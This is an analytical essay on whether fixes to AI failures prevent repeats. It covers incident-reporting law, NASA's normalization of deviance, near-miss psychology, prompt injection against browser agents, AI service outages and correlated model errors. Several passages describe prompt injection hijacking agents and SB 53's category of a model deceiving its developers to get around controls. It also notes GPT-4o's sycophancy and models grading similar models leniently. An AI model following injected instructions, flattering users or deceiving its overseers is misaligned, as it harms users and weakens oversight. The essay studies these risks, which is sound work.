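To find out whether a patch prevents repeats, researchers would need to define the failure before they look at the results. "A citation to a court decision that does not exist" is a good definition because anyone can check it, whereas "unreliable legal advice" would let an analyst decide afterwards that an awkward incident was a different problem. But a very narrow definition can make a patch look better than it is. After the limits on Grok's image editing, for instance, people could still make similar images by other routes, so researchers should also count close variants of a failure, such as invented quotations from real court decisions.

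They would also need the date of the patch and the version each person was using. Charlotin's list can't provide this. By Vaquill AI's count, 466 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers (79%) list the tool only as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Next, they would need to know exposure before and after the patch and have a comparison group that did not receive it. The invented figures below show why. Two similar groups of lawyers use the same legal tool, and the vendor patches it for only one group.

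| | Citations before | Invented before | Citations after | Invented after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched group | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 200,000 | 800 (0.4%) |
| Comparison group | 50,000 | 500 (1%) | 60,000 | 480 (0.8%) |

The rate of invented citations in the patched group fell by 60%, but the patch probably caused only part of that drop. The comparison group's rate also fell, perhaps because lawyers learned to ask better questions. Without the patch, the first group's rate would probably have been 0.8%, so the patch halved it. The number of invented citations in the patched group still rose by 60%, which on its own would make the patch look like a failure.

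Judging by the comparison group, the first group would probably have produced about 60,000 citations without the patch, 480 of them invented. With the patch, it produced 200,000, 800 of them invented. The patch halved the share of citations that were invented, but it led to 320 more invented citations overall because people used the tool so much more. They also got 140,000 extra citations, most of them genuine, so the patch may still have been worthwhile. The same design could test whether patches cause dependence if researchers also measured how well each group worked without the tool.

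A comparison group also matters because vendors usually patch a system after an unusually bad week, which tends to be followed by a better one even if the patch does nothing. Vendors could create fair comparison groups with little extra work, since many already release updates gradually. They would need to choose at random which customers get a patch first and keep the records. For a dangerous fault, though, it would be wrong to leave some customers unprotected for long.

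When a failure is rare, a vendor needs to see a lot of use without it before concluding that a fix worked, and a weekend may not be enough. Suppose a fault appears on average once in every 10,000 tasks. Even if a patch does nothing, there is a 37% chance that the next 10,000 tasks will run without a failure. The chance of seeing no failures drops below 5% only after about 30,000 tasks.

### What the law requires companies to report

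Two laws could in principle supply some of these data. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, and California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced models. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues described both laws and the European Commission's draft reporting forms.

The EU law defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The company must report a disruption of infrastructure within two days, a death within 10 days, and other cases within 15 days.

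SB 53 requires developers to report harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. They must also report when a model, outside a test, deceives them to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. They have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

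| What the test needs | Article 73 and the draft forms | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A failure defined in advance | Defines types of harm, not types of fault | Defines four types of critical incident |
| The date of the patch | Asks for an "end date", which may or may not be the date of the fix | Not part of the definition or deadlines |
| Exposure before and after | Not among the fields that Sidhu and colleagues describe | Not part of the definition or deadlines |
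| A comparison group | No | No |

The draft European forms come closer to what researchers need. They have fields for the software version, the likely cause, and the dates when the incident began, when it ended and when the company learned of it. But Sidhu and colleagues point out that the forms don't define the end of an incident, so one company could give the day it fixed the system and another the day the harm stopped.

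Most of the failures that vendors patch would never reach either regulator. An invented citation would not normally count as a critical safety incident in California or cause the kind of harm that Article 73 covers, and the Claude Code faults probably wouldn't either. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI. A stricter threshold spares regulators from handling large numbers of minor reports, but leaves them with too few cases to measure how often a common fault returns.

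Regulators could get much of the missing information without asking for more reports. They could require a company's final report on an incident to include the date and version of the fix and the number of tasks the system handled in the months before and after. Vendors already have most of these figures.

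## Does getting past repeated incidents lower safety standards?

Getting past repeated incidents can lower safety standards, and NASA's two space shuttle disasters are among the best-documented cases. Experiments suggest this happens partly because people often treat a lucky escape as a success, although that depends on how they interpret the escape. The evidence about AI companies is mixed. By the end of 2025, they had given agents (AI systems that act on a user's behalf) much wider access while warning that hostile instructions could still hijack the agents. But they had also added protections and tested how often attacks succeeded.

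### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. O-ring seals had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the years of decisions that led to the launch and described a pattern she called normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed.

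Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, describes a cycle that NASA and its contractor repeated for years:

1. A signal of danger appeared. Engineers had expected no damage to the O-rings, but a returning booster showed some.
2. The engineers analysed it and concluded that a second O-ring would hold if the first one failed.
3. They judged the risk acceptable in the formal review before the next flight.
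4. The shuttle flew and came back safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis.
5. The accepted damage became the new baseline, so engineers compared later damage with it instead of with their original expectation of none.

Each decision looked minor on its own. Vaughan considers the first one critical because it set the precedent for the rest.

Repairs helped keep the cycle going. When engineers found that even a piece of lint could damage an O-ring, they corrected the problem, and several flights then came back without damage. They also added heat-resistant putty as an extra seal. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, NASA came to see the risk as acceptable because the repeated fixes seemed to work. Vaughan told Astronomy that this went on "until accepting the failure was normal and routine for them".

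One repair, a new procedure that ensured the O-rings sat in the right position, also made erosion more likely. By mid-1985 the O-rings were eroding on every flight. Because the engineers had predicted the erosion, they took it as a sign that they understood the joint.

Other warnings were too ambiguous to break the pattern. In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three nights at about −7°C and came back with the worst O-ring damage up to then. Engineers suspected the cold but had no proof, and they did not expect such weather again, so nobody hurried to collect temperature data.

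Vaughan found that NASA's managers had followed every rule for launch decisions, although the public came to believe they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. She also found that the engineers who opposed the final launch had repeatedly recommended flying with known O-ring problems. The schedule still affected decisions, but through ordinary habits. As long as the numbers supported flying, the team could not interrupt the schedule to find out why the O-rings were behaving as they did.

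On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 12°C, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. But their charts were inconsistent. Some data suggested the O-rings would hold at −1°C, while other data showed problems on the warmest launch, at 24°C. NASA's managers challenged the analysis, as they normally did, and Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. Vaughan argues that NASA was right to demand numbers before approving a launch, but that engineers' hunches should have been enough to stop one. OpenAI faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it trusted positive user data over testers who felt the GPT-4o update was slightly off.

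### Why NASA's repairs did not last

In *System Effects*, Vaughan finds the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia 17 years later. Foam had been striking shuttles for years, and engineers had come to see it as harmless. After a large piece fatally damaged Columbia, the programme's manager at first discounted foam as the cause, saying "We were comfortable with it."

NASA made serious reforms after Challenger. It reviewed its list of critical parts, began recording every anomaly, and let engineers take part in the whole flight review. But its safety offices still got their funding from the activities they oversaw, and the White House and Congress later made budget decisions that undermined some of the improvements. Overseers also depended on the project teams for information, so they tended to see a problem as the teams had already defined it.

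NASA stopped shuttle flights to repair a cracked fuel duct because the threat was obvious, but it normalized ambiguous problems that the shuttle seemed to withstand. If AI vendors behave similarly, they will repair outages quickly but tolerate flaws that seldom cause visible harm.

Both shuttle cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organisations accept similar anomalies and come to no harm. Columbia is also not a fully independent confirmation of the theory, because Vaughan worked for the board that investigated it and the board compared its evidence with findings about Challenger.

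### How cost and workload cause drift

Standards can also slip without anyone formally accepting a known fault. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* summarises the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen's explanation of how this happens. In his model, an organisation goes bankrupt if it crosses one limit, gives its staff an unacceptable amount of work if it crosses a second, and becomes unsafe if it crosses a third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy and workers save effort to avoid overload, and both pressures push the organisation towards the safety limit.

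Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that people don't know exactly where the safety limit is, so they act on where they believe it is. That belief can stay wrong for a long time because a system with several layers of defence often survives the failure of one.

Suppose an AI agent asks for approval before every purchase. Users find the requests tiresome, and a rival's agent is faster. The vendor stops requiring approval for purchases under $10, then for familiar shops, then for anything under $100. Each change had a good reason and broke no rule, but nobody has tested whether the result is safe.

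A patch that makes the agent harder to deceive would move the real safety limit further away. Total risk would fall if the vendor kept its other safeguards, but it might not if the vendor used the extra margin to drop more approvals. Rasmussen's model explains this trade-off but can't determine which outcome will follow, because it doesn't predict how fast an organisation will drift. An analyst could also fit the model to almost any accident afterwards.

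### How people judge lucky escapes

Drift would be less dangerous if near misses made people more careful. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) tested whether they do. In the first study, students and people who worked for NASA rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and only a failure changed the ratings significantly.

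In further experiments, information about near misses made people more likely to choose the riskier option. In one of these, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups failure data but gave only one group an extra paragraph about a near miss. People who learned of near misses did not necessarily think failure had become less likely, but the situation felt less risky to them. A company's staff could therefore stop worrying about a danger even if the company still had an accurate estimate of it on file.

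Risk experts showed the effect too. Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a later study by the same researchers and a colleague, in which professional risk experts and members of the public made choices about floods and hurricanes. In both groups, people who had escaped earlier damage by chance bought less flood insurance and were less willing to evacuate.

However, the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier on Security, 2015) quotes research finding that people take more risk when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. When they see it as one that almost happened, they may take less. After a blocked attack on an AI agent, the vendor can likewise conclude either that its guardrail works or that an attacker got as far as the last guardrail.

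An experiment with real money found no general tendency to take more risk after near misses. In *Near-losses in insurance markets* (Heinrich, Seifert and Then, 2019), 160 people played 18 rounds with a roulette wheel that had 18 fields. Uninsured players lost 18 units of money if the wheel landed on one particular field, and the two fields beside it counted as near misses. Uninsured players would lose one unit per round on average, so the fair price of insurance was one unit.

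A near miss made no significant difference when people valued the insurance privately. When they traded with one another, buyers became slightly more cautious after a near miss, offering 0.256 units more, compared with an average bid of about 2.2 units across the experiment. But everyone knew the exact odds, so they could learn nothing about the danger from a near miss. NASA's engineers and AI vendors had to estimate the odds, so a lucky outcome could more easily mislead them.

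Results from cyber security are also mixed. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas* (2013), people who had experienced a near miss chose safer options when the researchers described the outcomes as gains. In a second experiment, recalling a data loss made people more careful than recalling a near miss did, while recalling a false alarm made them less careful.

Evidence from real evacuations is also somewhat reassuring. PreventionWeb describes research on people in South Carolina who evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. That unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions when Hurricane Fran threatened. So lucky escapes can make people less cautious, but organisations can't assume they always will, or that near misses are useless as warnings.

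### Are AI vendors normalizing prompt injection?

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides hostile instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email. The system may then follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argued in December 2025 that the industry was normalizing this weakness. Rehberger says models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker is involved, but companies still let the models' output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies lower their guard or skip human oversight. He concludes that they confuse "the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security".

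Willison had similar worries and wondered whether anyone would care until an attack caused serious economic harm. Willison's summary of the theory includes organisations that ignore safety protocols, but Vaughan found that NASA's staff had followed theirs. Looking for broken rules could therefore miss the problem. A better test is whether vendors allowed more access because nothing bad had happened.

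The two companies' public statements up to the time of Rehberger's essay allow a rough comparison.

| Date | Access | Warning | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic lets developers have Claude operate a computer | Claude may follow instructions in content it reads, even against the user's wishes | Advice to use an isolated machine with minimal privileges |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent can browse and act on websites | Users should give it only the access it needs | Approval before consequential actions, and monitoring |
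| August 2025 | Anthropic puts Claude in the Chrome browsers of 1,000 subscribers | 11.2% of test attacks still succeed | Site permissions, approvals and blocked categories of site |
| October 2025 | OpenAI releases Atlas, a browser whose agent can use signed-in accounts | Prompt injection is still an unsolved problem | A signed-out mode, and limits on running code and downloading files |
| November 2025 | Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome to all subscribers on its Max plan | About 1% of test attacks still succeed, which remains a meaningful risk | Further training and better detection |
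| December 2025 | Atlas remains available | Prompt injection may never be fully solved | A model trained against newly discovered attacks |

Access widened while the basic warning remained. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to isolate Claude from sensitive data, but a year later ordinary subscribers could use it in the browser where they read their email. This supports part of Rehberger's argument, since the companies knew about the weakness and expanded access anyway.

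But the protections improved too. In Anthropic's August tests, new defences cut the success rate of attacks from 23.6% to 11.2%. The 1% figure comes from a different test with a more persistent attacker, so it isn't strictly comparable, but the results point to real progress. NASA engineers accepted more O-ring damage over time, whereas Anthropic gave Claude more access while Claude's measured vulnerability was falling.

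The analogy with NASA requires a prior standard, a known departure from it and a relaxed baseline. Anthropic's 2024 advice is the closest to a prior standard, although it was guidance to developers and not a rule for Anthropic's own products. The companies knew about the departure, since they published the warnings themselves. It is harder to establish whether they relaxed the baseline, because Anthropic's announcements gave success rates but no maximum set in advance. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether 1% met an existing standard or Anthropic changed the standard to fit the product.

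Many responses to incidents also tighten standards. After the Claude Code faults, for example, Anthropic promised stricter release controls. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, markets introduced new curbs such as circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part.

The essay argues that safety concerns already slow AI's spread in high-consequence work. Of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as estimating criminal risk, most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed. These are good reasons to doubt that every industry will drift as NASA did. But general-purpose agents can bypass some of these limits, because a person can use a browser agent for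 a medical or financial task that no regulator has approved it to do.

### How much does a clean record prove?

Suppose each task has the same chance p of failure, and the tasks are independent. The chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly ask which p would give such a clean record only 5% of the time:

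(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 tasks and 0.003% after 100,000. This is evidence of safety, and a vendor would be wrong to ignore it.

The bound also shows that NASA's record was weak evidence of safety. The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger, which puts the upper bound on the chance of disaster at about 12%, or roughly one flight in eight. Even that figure holds only if the flights were alike, and the forecast for Challenger's launch was colder than for any before it.

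A change of task weakens the bound in the same way. An agent that has summarised 1,000 emails correctly may still be bad at booking flights. And if an agent has done the same ten tasks 100 times each, and always handles a given task the same way, those 1,000 runs amount to only ten independent trials, so the upper bound is about 26%.

Giving an agent new permissions can create new ways for it to fail and make each failure more harmful. At a million tasks a year, a 0.3% failure rate would mean 3,000 failures. That may be tolerable if each one is a poor summary, but not if the vendor has since allowed the agent to make payments.

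Attackers cause the greatest difficulty because their attempts aren't random trials. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 web pages safely, but only five contain hostile instructions. The upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3% for all pages but about 45% for hostile ones. If attackers learn that the agent can now reach bank accounts, the share of hostile pages will probably rise. They can also keep trying, and an attack that works one time in 100 has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

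Patches also complicate the count, because a vendor that retrains a model can no longer be sure the old record applies, even if the patch was an improvement. Most of the evidence may still be valid after a narrow repair to the harness, but a new model needs new tests. A vendor that adds up years of safe use across many versions could therefore be confident in a current version that has hardly been tried.

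### Signs of normalization and of learning

Complacent and careful companies may both expand a product after a year with few incidents. Their reasons for expanding, and what they do about known faults, are better evidence of their safety standards than the expansion itself.

| What to check | Sign of normalization | Sign of learning |
|---|---|---|
| A recurring defect | The company relabels it a known limitation and stops working on it | The company keeps it open and reports progress |
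| The threshold for a launch | The company loosens it after a patch or a quiet period | The company keeps it, or publishes new evidence for changing it |
| Wider access | The company relies on the lack of past attacks | The company tests the system with the new access |
| A blocked attack | The company counts it as a success | The company investigates how far it got |

NASA loosened its standard when it declared the shuttle "operational" after its fourth flight, which meant treating space travel as routine. Vaughan explains that this made further developmental testing impossible. Four successful flights could rule out only a loss rate above about 53%. After the Challenger accident, NASA promised always to treat the shuttle as experimental, but Vaughan reports that it was still treating it as operational before the Columbia accident.

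AI companies offer some partial examples of relabelling. When Google launched Antigravity, a programming tool with AI agents, in November 2025, it listed data theft through prompt injection as a known issue. Within two months, OpenAI went from calling prompt injection an unsolved problem to saying it may never be fully solved. However, Google said it was working on fixes, and OpenAI announced new defences along with its warning. Admitting that a weakness will last counts as normalization only if the company also stops trying to reduce the harm.

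Among the failures discussed earlier, Grok 4 comes closest to a case of loosened thresholds. Its prompt allowed some politically incorrect claims, even though xAI had removed a similar permission from Grok 3's prompt. But this was an instruction to the model, not a test it had to pass before release, and xAI may never have applied the stricter rule to Grok 4. OpenAI tightened its standards after the GPT-4o episode by adding a test for sycophancy.

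Outsiders could easily miss a loosened safety threshold, since vendors seldom publish which test results would stop a launch. For prompt injection, a vendor could state before each release the highest attack success rate it would accept, and for which tasks and permissions. Outsiders could then see whether the vendor later raised that rate, and ask why.

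## How dependent are users and organisations on a few AI services?

Hundreds of millions of people use a few AI services every week, but there is little evidence on how well they would cope without them. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all failing at once, so some people with a second vendor still had no working fallback. The Grok and Claude failures probably shared a cause, and ChatGPT's was probably separate. Models from different vendors also tend to make the same mistakes, and switching vendors doesn't solve that problem.

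### Use is easier to measure than dependence

By July 2026 OpenAI's platform had 900 million weekly users and 10 million users of its agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in the spring of 2025, so the number of weekly users grew by about 80% in little more than a year.

The time people save is more modest. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimated from an August 2025 survey that generative AI saved American workers 1.6% of all working hours. That is 38 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged across users and non-users. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the saving is probably larger now.

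Time saved is a measure of the harm an outage would do only if people can go back to working without AI. Suppose a report takes four hours by hand and three with a chatbot. Losing the chatbot adds an hour if the writer can still do the report by hand, but a writer who has forgotten how, or never learned, can't produce it at all.

An organisation could measure its dependence on an AI service directly by switching the service off for a day without warning and recording which tasks staff finished, how well they did them, and how long they took to move to an alternative. Published results from such drills are hard to find. After its June 2025 outage, OpenAI planned regular disaster recovery drills, but these test how fast OpenAI can restore the service, not how its customers manage without it.

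During an outage that affected Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, the University of Iowa's IT department said in a notice that it had seen no direct impact on campus users, and it suggested other tools for critical tasks. This is a small piece of evidence from the customers' side, and it is mildly reassuring, but students who stopped working during the outage might not have told the IT department.

A developer who keeps a backup model ready can switch to it almost immediately, though it may respond differently to the same prompts. Replacing a data centre takes much longer. Anthropic rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX, whose AI business, SpaceXAI, runs the rival chatbot Grok. The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* reports that Elon Musk has described the deal as a 180-day lease that either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. Musk also said SpaceX "might need it back at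 some point". The service that Claude's users rely on therefore depends partly on whether Anthropic could replace that capacity in three months.

Patches can hide dependence on a service only if they make its failures less noticeable, but outages have recently become more noticeable. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days on which users reported more than ten times as many problems with a service as on its median day. Across four major AI apps, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026).

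The increase may overstate how much reliability worsened. If Ookla used one median for the whole period, later days would have passed the threshold more easily as use grew. People may also report problems more readily when they rely on a service for work. But users clearly had many reminders in early 2026 that these services can fail, which counts against the idea that vendors' fixes have already removed the warning signs.

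### The outages of 3 September 2026

The table gives the main times in Pacific Time. All but the Gemini times come from the companies' status pages and statements, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. The Gemini times come from Ars Technica, as cited in Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*.

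| Service | Began | Ended | What failed | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 6:23 am | 9:16 am | Website, API, Claude Code and Cowork | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 6:30 am | About 10 am | Website, apps, API and Grok on X | An outage at its Memphis data centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 am | 8:17 am, with more errors later | Access on several platforms | A routing error |
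| Gemini | About 7:45 am | About 8:15 am | Users complained and some API calls failed | None, as Google reported no incident |

The routing error lasted 34 minutes, but OpenAI's status page showed a disruption of almost two hours. OpenAI opened the incident at 7:58 am and closed it at 9:55 am, according to Pulsetic's *OpenAI Status · History · Incident #6946* (2026).

Claude's and Grok's problems most likely had a common cause. They began within seven minutes of each other, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* notes that Anthropic had rented all the computing capacity at Colossus 1 in Memphis. Grok presumably runs on other machines, so the fault would have had to affect both sets, as a power or network failure could.

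Anthropic has not confirmed this. Its spokesperson named no outside supplier, and the company also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. But chance alone is a poor explanation for the timing. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report February 2026* (2026) reports 55 incidents at Anthropic that month, or about one every 12 hours. At that rate, the chance of one starting within seven minutes of a given Grok outage is about 2%.

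The evidence that ChatGPT shared the common cause is much weaker. Its problems began 80 minutes after Claude's, and WIRED reported that OpenAI cited no external source. CircleID reports that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and the network company Cloudflare had reported no major incidents when Ars Technica checked. A supplier that does not appear on public status pages could still have been involved.

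Some users on X suggested that people who lost access to Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The order of the outages fits this explanation, and a surge in traffic can expose a routing fault, but OpenAI did not mention a surge. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing its hourly traffic for that morning.

Coincidence is a reasonable explanation for ChatGPT's part in the outages, though displaced users may also have contributed. IsDown counted 23 incidents at OpenAI in February, all but one of them minor, and Pulsetic classed the September incident as minor too. At February's rate, there was about a 9% chance that an OpenAI incident would start during Claude's outage. The chance was probably higher on a weekday morning, when services are busy and engineers are making changes.

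The reports about Gemini look more like a side effect of OpenAI's routing error. They began and ended within about two minutes of the error, as one would expect if ChatGPT's users were trying Gemini instead. Some people may also have blamed Gemini for another service's failure, although that would not explain the failed API calls.

SpaceXAI did not say what had gone wrong in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes Musk as saying the company was "taking corrective action to ensure this does not happen again". Customers can't judge whether the repair would prevent another joint failure without knowing the cause.

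The cause made little difference to customers that morning because, as CircleID points out, separate failures at around the same time can disrupt an organisation much as a shared one does. A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its backup could have lost both for at least half an hour. But the published accounts mostly give times and error rates, which don't show how many people missed a deadline and how many were barely affected. In Gizmodo's *All the Major AI Chatbots Are Experiencing Outages Right Now*, Anthropic's spokesperson said the company knew Claude was "part of how many of you get work done".

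A backup AI service can be less reliable than calculations suggest. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* calculates from the companies' figures that ChatGPT was down for about eight hours in 90 days and Claude's website for about 13. If these failures were independent, both would be down at the same time for only about three minutes in 90 days, or one half-hour overlap every two to three years.

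Outages at different AI services seem to overlap more often than they would if they were independent. ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed on one morning in June 2024, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024), and ChatGPT and Claude went down together in April 2026 (LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026)). Shared suppliers could explain this, but so could busy hours and users moving from one service to another. Whichever explanation is right, a customer who assumed outages were independent would underestimate the risk of losing several services at once.

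### Did OpenAI's promised remedies prevent later outages?

OpenAI has published write-ups of its outages for several years, so outsiders can compare the fixes it promised with later failures. It has often fixed a specific fault and later had a related one, although its most recent documented outages have been shorter.

| Date | What set off the outage | Duration | Main remedies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
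| February 2023 | Maintenance disabled copies of a database | About 14 hours | A review of the database strategy |
| November 2023 | Maintenance disabled both copies of a database | About 3.5 hours | Reviews before maintenance, and spare capacity during it |
| December 2024 | New monitoring software overloaded the system that manages servers | Over 4 hours | Gradual rollouts, emergency access and faster recovery |
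| June 2025 | An automatic update cut servers off the network | About 15 hours | Controlled updates and recovery drills |
| February 2026 | A deployment deleted a routing resource | 20 minutes | A block on deleting such resources |
| March 2026 | Lifting a safety pause released a backlog of changes | 30 minutes | Limits on running queued changes together |
| July 2026 | A configuration conflicted with an internal service | 51 minutes, then 34 | Stricter checks and earlier detection |

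The two outages of 2023 are the clearest case of a repeated failure. In February, OpenAI (2023) lost several read replicas, which are database copies that answer queries to spare the main copy. They did not recover after a cloud provider's routine maintenance, and nothing replaced them automatically. OpenAI said it was planning designs that could better survive the loss of individual servers. Nine months later, maintenance on one database made both of its read replicas fail at once, and up to 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* dates this outage to 21 November without giving a year, but Android Authority's *ChatGPT back up after hours long outage* (2023) quoted the same status messages on that day in 2023.

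OpenAI's second set of remedies was more concrete. It stopped similar maintenance until further notice and promised to keep spare database capacity ready in the regions that hosted critical services. Even so, a change to a production database caused errors for 11 minutes the following week (OpenAI (2023)). On 26 December 2024, a power failure at a cloud provider's data centre made critical databases unavailable, and OpenAI again lacked an automatic fallback. It had copies in other regions, but the provider had to switch to them by hand, and ChatGPT took almost eight hours to recover fully.

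OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the outage of 11 December 2024 began when engineers, trying to improve reliability, installed software to monitor Kubernetes, the system that manages the company's groups of servers. The software made every server simultaneously send Kubernetes requests that took a lot of computing to handle. The test group had been too small to show the problem. Servers also kept a temporary record of one another's addresses, so they went on working for up to 20 minutes while the faulty software spread. When the records expired, services could no longer find each other.

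Engineers identified the cause within minutes but could not remove the software, because they needed the overloaded system to do it. OpenAI promised to roll out all infrastructure configuration changes gradually, deliberately rehearse failures and build emergency access. Sixteen days earlier, another Kubernetes change made everywhere at once had caused errors for up to 23% of requests from business customers on the Enterprise plan (OpenAI's *Elevated Error Rate for ChatGPT and API* (2024)).

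Another gap in OpenAI's emergency access emerged in June 2025, when it lacked a tool for reconnecting servers. OpenAI may have literally kept its promise, which covered access to Kubernetes, because the missing tool concerned the network. But asking how engineers would regain control after any large failure might have revealed both gaps.

Gradual rollouts also remained a weak point. In February 2026 OpenAI deployed a faulty update to clusters serving most of ChatGPT's traffic, although it paused the rollout before the update affected other clusters. After the configuration error of July 2026, it promised to detect problems before a change reached all users, which had already been a main aim of the first remedy in December 2024.

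In March 2026, a safeguard helped cause the failure. A circuit breaker, which pauses automated operations to prevent damage, had stopped some changes to the allocation of servers. Other software kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the circuit breaker was released, the changes all ran at once and took many servers out of service (OpenAI).

The durations are better evidence for the rival account, that patches make the service safer. None of the 2026 disruptions in the table lasted an hour, whereas the earlier ones lasted 3.5 to 15 hours. OpenAI had promised faster recovery, among other remedies, in December 2024. The table covers only selected outages, so it can't show whether they became rarer, and OpenAI may now write up smaller incidents than it used to. Some causes also remain outside OpenAI's control, such as the supplier's maintenance error of July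 2026.

### When different models make the same mistake

People notice an outage because they get no answer. In a silent common-cause failure, several models give the same wrong answer and nobody gets a warning. Suppose a bank uses one vendor's model to read loan applications and another vendor's to check the results. If both misread the same unusual kind of income, the second model will approve the first one's mistake, and the bank will believe the result is correct.

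*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options and the wrong answers are equally tempting, two wrong models would agree by chance only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design had more similar errors, as did larger and more accurate models from different companies.

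This matters for checking. In a hypothetical case, two models each get 10% of questions wrong, and a person reviews every question where they disagree.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the second model is also wrong when the first is | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that they then choose the same wrong answer | 33% | 60% |
| Questions with the same wrong answer from both | 0.3% | 3% |
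| Share of the first model's mistakes that the reviewer sees | 97% | 70% |

The second model is still useful in the right-hand column because it brings most mistakes to someone's attention. But nine times as many get through as the bank would expect if it assumed that the two models made mistakes independently. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions that a bank would have to replace with measurements from its own work.

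*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), by Goel and colleagues, found a similar pattern using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. Models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. When one model graded others, it tended to give higher scores to those whose mistakes resembled its own. A company that chooses the checking model that agrees most often with its main model could therefore be choosing the one least able to find the main model's errors.

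Some of the agreement may be harmless. Test questions can have misleading wording or wrong official answers, so several good models may be marked wrong for correct answers. Both studies also tested models that are now old, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Newer models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so even highly correlated errors might cause less harm in total.

A checker should use different evidence from the model it checks. For a legal citation, a program that looks it up in a court database is better than a second model that relies on what it learned in training. Human reviewers can also help if they still have the skill and time to disagree. To measure how much two models' errors overlap, an organisation can give both of them old cases with known outcomes and count how often both get the same case wrong.

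### What financial supervisors require

Banks and insurers face some of the strictest rules on dependence on technology suppliers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a "critical or important" function. Firms must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also test their continuity plans at least once a year.

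DORA's exit rules require firms to plan for a deterioration in the quality of a service as well as a complete outage. This could include a decline like the one in Claude Code. But a bank might decide that a chatbot its staff use to draft letters does not support a critical function, and so does not need an exit plan. If the staff later start relying on it for more important work, the bank will have no tested exit unless it revises that decision.

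The EU's financial supervisors can also designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it directly. Their first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not OpenAI or Anthropic. This oversight still partly covers some AI use, because banks can reach many models through those clouds. But overseeing a cloud company is different from overseeing how a developer tests a change to a model's weights.

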